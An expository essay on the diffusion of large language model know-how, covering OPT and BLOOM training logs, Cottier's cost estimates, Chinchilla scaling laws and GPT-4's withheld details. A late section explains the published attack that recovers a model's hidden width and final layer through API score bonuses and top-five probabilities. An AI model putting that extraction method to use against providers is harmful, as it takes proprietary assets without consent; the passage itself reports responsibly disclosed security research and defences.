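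The second was divergence, in which the model's prediction error suddenly climbs instead of falling. The engineers learned to restart from an earlier copy of the model with a lower learning rate, choosing a copy from before certain internal values had begun to grow out of control. Because of these restarts, the learning rate did not fall in a straight line as planned. Early in the run they also lowered the cap on the size of each correction from 1.0, the value in the GPT-3 paper, to 0.3. Other remedies failed. For example, they switched to a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back.

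Meta could not have learned most of this from the GPT-3 paper. Hardware failures depend on the cluster. OpenAI had trained on an older chip, the V100, and Zhang's team was surprised to find that the best settings seemed to differ between the V100 and their own A100s. Many of the problems were also hard to reproduce in smaller models, so small trial runs were of limited use. Instability did not even increase consistently with size, since a version with 66 billion weights was less stable than the full one. OpenAI may have had similar instabilities, and a log of its run might then have helped, but its account of training does not mention any.

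Meta's log is also limited, because Zhang and colleagues lacked the resources to test each mid-run change separately and often did not know which ones had worked. The laser builders Collins interviewed were in much the same position. OPT also inherited at least one inefficient choice from GPT-3, its low ratio of training text to weights. DeepMind showed that this ratio was wasteful in March 2022, after Meta's run had ended.

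People disagree about how well OPT reproduced GPT-3. In tests without examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3's published scores on ten of 16 tasks, but many people who used both models thought OPT was clearly worse.

Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says that Meta published the logbook to help other researchers build on the work, and cites the Partnership on AI's guidelines for responsible publication. Meta released the training code and most of the smaller models openly, but shared the largest model's weights only with approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence.

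Engineers still pass on this kind of knowledge in person. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a course for people who already know supercomputers, covers hardware failures, saved copies of the model and automatic restarts, with advice based on training runs on the laboratory's own machines. Marin, a later open project, saw sudden jumps in error while training a model with 32 billion weights. Many of the people the team consulted said such jumps were fine if the model recovered quickly, but the team still tried several fixes, including a tighter limit on the size of corrections to the weights, as Meta had done.

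### BLOOM

BLOOM, which BigScience released in July 2022, has 176 billion weights. The AI company Hugging Face did the most to start the project, and French state research agencies contributed more than $3 million of compute. BLOOM copied GPT-3 less closely than the other two models did. BigScience used GPT-3's approximate size and general type of architecture, but had to gather its own data because it wanted a multilingual model. Like EleutherAI and Meta, it used Megatron to divide the model between chips.

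BigScience ran a series of experiments with a 108-billion-weight model in 2021 before its final training run. *ML Engineering* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) lists public logs for both the experiments and the final run. That run took about three and a half months on 384 A100 chips, and its error jumped frequently. To cope, the team added a normalisation step near the model's input and regularly saved copies of the model.

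### Cottier's estimates

In late 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to work out how much each kind of disclosure had mattered. His *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is a series of case studies on GPT-3 and the models that followed it. He estimated what the published details had saved and what publishing the details OpenAI withheld would have saved.

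| Detail | Recipient | Best guess of saving | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hyperparameters (published) | Any team replicating GPT-3 | 8% of compute, or $440,000 | 1 to 20%, or $68,000 to $1.6 million | One practitioner's estimate and Cottier's own |
| Hyperparameters (published) | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks | EleutherAI's statement that it could not afford a search |
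| Training code (withheld) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months | More than a year of work on its own code |
| Training code (withheld) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks | A project of about 11 weeks |
| Data and processing code (withheld) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks | Several days spent on removing duplicates alone |

These are one researcher's judgements. The intervals express how confident Cottier was, and nobody has measured the quantities themselves.

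To get the 8 percent figure, Cottier first estimated how much of a project's compute goes into finding good settings. His own guess was 35 percent, with a range of 10 to 80. A researcher who had trained large models in industry suggested about 10 percent, and was sure that it was between 1 and 30. Cottier gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own, for an average of (3 × 10 + 35) / 4, or about 16 percent. He then halved this because a team without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of other published models. To convert the result to dollars, he applied it to his estimate of OPT's total compute cost, $6 million.

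The halving is the weakest step, since no evidence favors a half over a quarter or three quarters. But the saving is modest whichever fraction is used. Saving 8 percent of the compute makes training about 1.09 times as efficient, and even saving 20 percent makes it only 1.25 times as efficient. Waiting for better chips saved far more. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT, and attributes most of the difference to hardware.

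The estimates for code are larger but rest on less evidence. Cottier reasoned that EleutherAI had spent over a year on its code and that having OpenAI's would have saved it a significant part of that time. OpenAI's code could not have saved all of it, because training code has to suit the hardware it runs on. A researcher told Cottier that every company's hardware differs somewhat and that designing around it is important.

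Access to code would probably have saved EleutherAI the most time, followed by data and then hyperparameters. Yet Cottier concluded that hyperparameters and other written details had done more than code, datasets or weights to spread the technology. Both can be true because developers published the written details immediately, while open code and weights for models of this type came much later or not at all. Of the nine models he studied, five had no public training code, and only GPT-NeoX-20B came with its full dataset.

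### Why the same code was worth more to EleutherAI

Cottier attributes the difference between two months and two weeks to how many skilled people each group had and how experienced they were. Meta already had software for training large models and had built an ordinary model with 13 billion weights and a sparse one with 1.1 trillion, so writing its own version of OpenAI's code would have taken little extra time. EleutherAI was building its system alongside other commitments, so each missing piece took longer to replace.

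As a share of each project's length, however, the two savings are similar. Two months is roughly a seventh of the 14 months EleutherAI worked on its code, and two weeks is a little under a fifth of Meta's 11 weeks. On Cottier's figures, the volunteers would have saved more calendar time by having the code mainly because they worked more slowly.

The published settings are a clearer case. Meta could start from its own earlier settings and had enough chips for ten false starts. EleutherAI had no budget to search for settings at full size, and a bad learning rate could have ruined its one big run. An average saving of 8 percent understates the value of published settings to such a group, which needs them to attempt the run at a tolerable risk.

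Capability also moved in the other direction when Meta trained OPT on part of the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had made without funding. Cottier thinks this may have saved Meta more than a week, but he is unsure because using other people's data can also cause problems.

### What the leading laboratories gained

Google and DeepMind, then separate laboratories with the same parent company, had the engineers, data and compute to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. According to Rethink Priorities, they seem not to have appreciated how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. The GPT-3 paper showed both. Its results for eight models improved steadily across a thousandfold range of sizes, which was a much stronger argument for building a bigger one than a single impressive model would have been.

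DeepMind had been following scaling more closely and reacted sooner. By Cottier's estimate, it had trained Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the paper appeared. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Neither was trying to copy GPT-3. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of Cottier's series, calls this route incremental research and finds that it was the main way developers got a GPT-3-class model until Meta released OPT.

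By the time open code and weights arrived in 2022, these laboratories already had better models and private code that did the same job. Cottier was 90 percent confident that such late releases of code would speed up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month. He expected the open weights of OPT and BLOOM to help mostly with applications, by letting more people experiment with prompts and further training. He estimated this gain at about half a month of progress, with a range of zero to two months.

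If a leading rival mainly learns that an approach works, the date of the announcement matters more to it than how complete the paper is. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models.

### The forecasts four years on

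Cottier noticed that in 2022 even the leading companies almost always published their hyperparameters. He suggested that detailed papers made results more credible and helped attract researchers, who like their work to be reproducible. But he expected commercial and safety concerns to prevail as models improved. He was 70 percent confident that the top three developers would become more secretive on average, and 65 percent confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models.

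He was right about the direction, and the change came quickly. OpenAI's next major report, on GPT-4, left out the architecture and training compute in March 2023. Google has kept the weights of its main Gemini models private. These companies now publish more pages about testing and safety than OpenAI did in 2020, but tables like the one EleutherAI used to choose its learning rate have largely disappeared.

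Cottier also predicted that secrecy at some developers would continue to prompt openness at others. He gave a 70 percent chance that, for the next five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the best results and deliberately share what it had. That period ends in late 2027, but the prediction has held up well so far. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights and method of its reasoning model R1 a few months after OpenAI announced o1. Companies other than the most secretive ones also continue to publish detailed reports. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) was able to list 36 pretraining innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

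## Chinchilla: one published scaling rule

Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind described in a paper in March 2022. It had 70 billion weights, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but it trained on more than four times as much text and did better on almost every test. DeepMind kept the model private, so other developers got only the paper. The paper gave them a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and amount of training text: about 20 tokens for each weight (usually called a parameter). Available estimates suggest that this one-sentence rule saved far more compute than GPT-3's full table of settings.

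### A larger model or more text

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) explains the arithmetic. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6 × N × D operations. On a fixed budget, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they have to get this choice right beforehand.

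Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In their results, the best number of weights grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^0.27, where C is the amount of compute. A developer who followed this rule with ten times the compute would build a model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

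The large models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3 and the larger Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens each. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had 530 billion weights and trained on 270 billion tokens, about one token for every two weights.

### DeepMind's three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They compared the models by loss, a measure of prediction error that is the logarithm of perplexity, and estimated the best balance in three ways:

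- Training curves: they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss for each amount of compute.
- Fixed budgets: they set nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. Very small models could not learn enough and very large ones read too little text, so the losses formed a valley. They fitted a parabola to find the bottom of each valley, then extended the trend to larger budgets.
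- Fitted formula: they fitted a single equation for loss to all the results.

| Method | Best number of weights grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

All three methods indicate that a developer should increase model size and training text at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold.

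Hoffmann and colleagues blame part of the disagreement on the learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate is still high and the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found another cause. Kaplan's team did not count the weights that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small model.

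### The loss formula and a worked example

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of weights and tokens, as before. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. The term A / N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited training. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how quickly they shrink. DeepMind's printed values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

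With these values, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited training text adds about 0.25, so more text could have reduced the loss far more than extra weights could. For Chinchilla the two figures are about 0.08 and 0.16. Compared with Gopher, its smaller size raises the loss by about 0.03, while its additional training text lowers it by about 0.09.

The rule of thumb is easier to use. Suppose a developer has 10^24 operations to spend. Twenty tokens per weight means D = 20N, so

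C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(10^24 / 120) ≈ 91 billion weights

D = 20N ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens

A developer who trained on the usual 300 billion tokens would have used the same budget for a model with about 556 billion weights, slightly larger than Megatron-Turing NLG.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher.

| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
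|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 280 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 300 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (varied reasoning tasks) | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and did worse on four. Its average was above the 63.4 percent that expert forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later. It was also much cheaper to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size.

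The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, the way it split text into tokens and the precision of the weights it stored during training. In a small trial, the new algorithm and higher precision clearly lowered the loss, so they probably explain some of Chinchilla's lead. A smaller experiment was better controlled. For a training budget of 10^21 operations, the best model size was 4.7 billion weights under Kaplan's rule and 2.9 billion under DeepMind's. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of roughly each size with the same settings, and the smaller one finished with a lower loss.

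### What the rule was worth

Ho and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would save by switching from Kaplan's rule to DeepMind's. The saving was 1.75-fold for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold for one on the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight model of 2022. At their estimate of the field's pace, a fourfold saving equals about 16 months of progress. Cottier estimated a saving of only 1.09-fold from all of GPT-3's published hyperparameters.

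These figures come from formulas and assume that developers had been following Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at 3.7-fold for the largest models of 2023, but warn that the rule used for many models is unknown. GPT-3 and PaLM, however, were trained on 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per weight, close to what Kaplan's rule recommends. The two rules roughly agree for small models and diverge as compute grows, so the largest developers had the most to gain.

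Training sets grew quickly after the paper. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) and *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) give figures for several later models:

| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
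| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | about 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | about 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | about 860 |

By 2023, Meta was training a model one-fortieth the size of Gopher on almost seven times as much text. The newer models went far beyond 20 tokens per weight because a smaller model costs less to run after training, and DeepMind's rule doesn't account for that cost.

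Developers also copied DeepMind's fixed-budget method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Amazon and Waymo among those that have used it. For its largest Llama 3 model, Meta ran its own version with budgets of up to 10^22 operations. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this pointed to 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, about 41 tokens per weight. Repeating the experiment is useful because the best ratio depends on the data. DeepSeek found that better data calls for fewer tokens per weight. The one-sentence rule is a good starting point, but a developer who wants more precision has to pay for test runs.

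### The 2024 replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce DeepMind's fitted formula. They reconstructed about 240 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, taking each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these runs badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per weight, although DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla.

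Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical training set. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why the paper's margins of error were so narrow. They calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

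Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which imply about 20 tokens per weight. The uncertainty is still wide for very large models trained with 10^26 operations or more, where their results are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per weight.

The error did little harm to people who used the rule of thumb, because the rule didn't depend on the fitted formula. The training-curve and fixed-budget methods both gave ratios near 20. The formula had given about 40 billion weights for Gopher's budget, but DeepMind built Chinchilla at 70 billion, the upper end of the range its methods gave.

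Even a developer who trusted the flawed formula would have received most of the benefit. The corrected formula gives these losses for three ways of spending Gopher's budget:

| Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher's size) | 0.34 trillion | 1.993 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla's size) | 1.37 trillion | 1.974 |
| 40 billion (the flawed formula's advice) | 2.4 trillion | 1.978 |

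The differences look small because 1.82 of the loss is unavoidable. Moving from 280 billion weights to 40 billion achieves about four fifths of the improvement from moving to 70 billion. A moderate error in size raises the loss only slightly near the optimum, but Kaplan's advice was much further from it.

The ratio is also robust to errors in the inputs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the model sizes listed in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15 percent from the sizes implied by the models' dimensions. The best ratio stayed near 20 whichever set of sizes they used. Larger distortions could change the result, particularly if they affected small and large models differently.

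Mistakes in a published method can still be expensive at scale. Czech and colleagues found that fitting parabolas introduces a bias. They estimate that for Llama 3, this bias overstated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent and wasted 6.5 percent of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million. When they applied the fixed-budget method to the Chinchilla paper's data, the estimated waste was 38 percent before they removed unsuitable test runs and 12.5 percent afterwards.

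### Who learned something new

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in May 2026 that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. If so, the paper gave these two companies little more than confirmation. But the post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, does not explain how or when they found out. It also later lists the scaling laws among "important secrets that one company had", which is hard to reconcile with three companies knowing them. (The post's broader estimate is that insiders are about two and a half months ahead.)

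Other capable developers either didn't know the rule or didn't act on it. PaLM was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, and Ho and colleagues think Google probably trained it before the rule was available, even though DeepMind was a sister company. Meta's OPT-175B had a similarly low ratio. These companies had the chips and staff to use the rule immediately, so they probably gained the most from its publication.

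It is unknown how much sooner they learned it. If several companies had already found the rule, others would probably have followed before long, and the paper may have saved them only some of the 16 months that a fourfold saving corresponds to. Developers with small budgets saved less training compute, but they benefited from getting the same performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

The rule would also have been hard to keep secret. If DeepMind had published only Chinchilla's size, token count and test scores, readers could have worked out most of it by comparing them with Gopher's. Most reports on open models still state the number of training tokens, and anyone can count the weights in a model they have downloaded. To hide a rule like this, a developer has to omit the experiments behind it and also either the model's size or its token count.

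### Why small models now read far more text

DeepMind's rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a popular model can use more compute answering users than it took to train. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, a third of what training takes. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it read in training, it has used about as much compute answering them as it took to train.

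The model in the worked example has 91 billion weights and 1.8 trillion training tokens. By the corrected formula, a model half that size could match its loss if trained on about 4.8 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model would take about 31 percent more compute, but running it would take half as much per token. The savings would offset the extra training compute after the smaller model had processed about 3.4 trillion tokens for users.

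Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) worked out this trade-off in general in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, and found that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than DeepMind's rule recommends. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per weight, though formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to weights overestimate the benefit of the extra text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* adds that some systems generate many answers to each question, which multiplies the cost of running them and further favours small models.

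Training far past 20 tokens per weight is now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives medians for 257 base models whose developers report both size and token count:

| Type of model | Median tokens per weight |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion weights | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active weight |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights, the active ones, for each token.)

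The ratio falls as models get larger, partly because multiplying the training text takes much more compute for a large model. Czech and colleagues say that developers often train the largest models in leading families near the compute-optimal point, so the original question of how to balance size and text still matters for the runs that use the most compute.

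## GPT-4: a report without technical details

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The accompanying 98-page report covered test results and safety but included almost nothing about how OpenAI had built the model, so rivals could not copy its settings as EleutherAI and Meta had copied GPT-3's. Unnamed sources soon supplied some of the missing details, and in 2024 researchers found a way to measure part of a model's architecture through its paid API. Other companies matched GPT-4 after roughly a year.

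### What OpenAI published and withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave "no further details" about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

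A year later, the public still had none of these details. In the May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, GPT-4 got zero for data size, data sources, compute, training time and number of chips. OpenAI earned credit for listing the stages of training and describing how it filtered out erotic text.

The test results gave rivals a target. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, while the best model from any other developer had reached 75.2. The results also gave rivals a hint about method, because the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after training on human feedback. This suggests that its exam ability came mostly from pretraining.

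OpenAI was most forthcoming about prediction. It could not afford to tune settings on the full-sized model, so it developed training methods that behaved predictably at every size. It trained small models with these methods and fitted the formula

L(C) = a × C^b + c

to their losses, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the formula predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. Rivals learned that cheap runs could forecast the result of a very expensive one. But OpenAI did not describe the methods that made the small runs so informative, and its charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

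### The argument over secrecy

In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023), Vincent reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding GPT-4's technical details. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had occupied nearly the whole company for a very long time and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. He expected safety to become a stronger reason as models became capable of great harm, and said OpenAI had been wrong to be so open in the past.

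Critics objected most to the secrecy about training data. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data-mapping company Nomic AI, argued in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (2023) that a model's data shapes its biases, so people who don't know what it contains can't judge where the model is unsuitable. Schmidt also suspected a legal motive, because copyright holders find it harder to sue over data they can't see. When Vincent raised this possibility, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. Sutskever did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material.

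William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had a right to its secrets but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes for a model they knew so little about. Sutskever agreed that wider study would help, and OpenAI had given some research institutions access to its systems. Jess Whittlestone of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not want individual companies to make such decisions alone.

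These critics wanted the details so they could check and fix the model, while OpenAI was worried about competitors. A full list of data sources would have helped both the critics and the competitors, so OpenAI and its critics could not settle the dispute by agreeing on the facts.

### The leaks

In June 2023 George Hotz, a well-known hacker who founded the driving-software company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model made of eight parts with 220 billion weights each. In July the industry analysts Patel and Wong published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), with most of the details behind a paywall. Readers soon leaked those too. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists the main claims:

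- Size: about 1.8 trillion weights in 120 layers.
- Experts: 16, with about 111 billion weights each, of which the model uses two at a time.
- Data: about 13 trillion tokens of text and code.
- Training cost: about $63 million.

OpenAI did not comment on Hotz's claims, and Patel and Wong did not name their sources. The two accounts disagree about the number of experts but agree on the total number of parameters, since 8 × 220 billion and 16 × 111 billion are both nearly 1.8 trillion. This agreement is weak confirmation, because both accounts may rely on the same sources.

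If the July figures are right, a reader can estimate the compute that OpenAI withheld. Two experts have about 222 billion weights, so training took at least 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion, or about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. That is around 55 times as many as GPT-3's training took.

Outsiders could also have guessed the general design without a leak. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written in the month of GPT-4's release, suggested a mixture of experts, partly because an ordinary model of the size under discussion would have needed about 60 times as much text as was available for GPT-3. Patel and Wong argue from speed. To produce each token, the chips have to read every weight the model uses from memory. By their calculation, even eight H100 chips could not read a trillion weights fast enough to serve a user at 33 tokens per second.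 Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed, on older chips and at a low price. A model with more than a trillion weights could do this only if it used a fraction of them for each token. This part of the design was observable, in the terms of RAND's study of insights.

### How outputs reveal a model's width

OpenAI published the width (the number of values that represent each token internally) of all eight GPT-3 models, but not of GPT-4. In March 2024, two teams independently showed how to recover a model's width from its outputs.

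The method works because a model turns a fairly small set of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For example, a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four words might calculate two numbers, a and b, for each prompt and score the words as a, b, a + b and a − b. One prompt might produce the scores (1, 2, 3, −1) and another (3, 1, 4, 2). A third might produce (4, 3, 7, 1), which is the sum of the first two. Every other prompt an outsider tries will also produce a combination of the first two sets of scores, which reveals that the width is two.

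Real models follow the same rule with larger numbers. The model's last step multiplies a vector of h internal values, where h is the model's width, by a fixed matrix W that has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The resulting lists of l scores can vary in only h independent directions, and h is much smaller than l. To estimate h, an outsider collects more than h lists, puts them in a table and calculates its rank, the number of rows that are not combinations of the others. Because computers round their results, the calculation never gives the exact rank, so the outsider looks for the point where the remaining variation drops sharply to almost nothing. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on six open models and got within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, it found 757 instead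 of 768 because that model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial services don't give users the full list of scores. But OpenAI's service gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus to any token's score. A user could add a huge bonus to four unlikely tokens, which put them in the top five alongside the token that was normally most likely. Subtracting the bonus then showed how each of the four had originally compared with that token. By repeating this with other tokens, the user could reconstruct as much of the list as the calculation needed.

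With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

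OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The other team, which had no such agreement, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024). Neither team reported a width for GPT-4, although its interface offered the same options.

A rival could do little with this number. Width tends to rise with a model's total size, and 4,096 is the width of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama and a third of GPT-3's 12,288, which suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo was much smaller than GPT-3. But a mixture-of-experts model can have many more weights at the same width, so the size remains uncertain. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical use for the final layer and no obvious way to extract the layers before it.

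OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the Carlini team warned them. The team had suggested several defences, such as forbidding users from combining score bonuses with probabilities in one request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It also suggested adding noise to the scores or padding the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is. Finlayson and colleagues preferred to leave the outputs visible because the pattern in a model's scores works as a signature. Customers can use it to check which model they are paying for and whether the provider has changed it without telling them.

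### How long the lead lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one capability index, which gives a rough date for when others caught up with GPT-4.

| Model | Developer | Release | Index (90% interval) | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) | |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 2023 | 119.5 (113.4 to 123.8) | 4 |
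| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | February 2024 | 126.5 (122.1 to 128.9) | 11½ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 127.2 (122.6 to 129.4) | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 129.0 (124.7 to 130.8) | 16 |

On the central estimates, Anthropic took almost a year to match GPT-4, and Meta, which released its model's weights, took 16 months. But the intervals around the scores are wide. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its range, Anthropic's smaller Claude Instant, which scored 121.1, had already matched it in August 2023.

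These dates show no clear effect of secrecy. By Cottier's estimates, DeepMind took seven months to surpass GPT-3 and Google took 18, and both had OpenAI's detailed paper. The delays after GPT-4 are within the same range. However, companies were spending far more on language models by 2023, which should have shortened the delays, so secrecy may have slowed rivals by some months that the extra spending offset. People also carried knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the first company to catch up.

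OpenAI may have gained more by keeping quiet about the model itself. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. During those months, rivals didn't even know that such a good model was possible.

The leaked architecture probably didn't speed up rivals much. Google had published a large mixture-of-experts model, Switch Transformer, years earlier, so the main news was that OpenAI had made the approach work at this scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached GPT-4's level without a mixture of experts. The leaks could have influenced Claude 3, which appeared more than seven months later and whose architecture Anthropic has not published. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI kept the design secret because others could replicate it, and they expected at least eight companies to match GPT-4 soon.

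### How much know-how explains

Mertens and colleagues, at MIT, studied the value of secrets statistically. They used compute, release period and developer to predict the MMLU-Pro scores (in log-odds) of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attributed whatever these factors didn't explain to the individual model.

They convert each effect into an equivalent amount of compute. For example, models from the last period scored about 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first period with the same compute and developer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, so the later date was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute. This is their estimate of the progress all developers shared. It doesn't show how much of that progress came from technical reports rather than shared code, people changing jobs or independent discovery.

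At the frontier, compute mattered far more. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The study divides the improvement between them as follows:

| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technology | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | +2.5 |

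GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, a much larger increase than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. This difference is the basis of the finding that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

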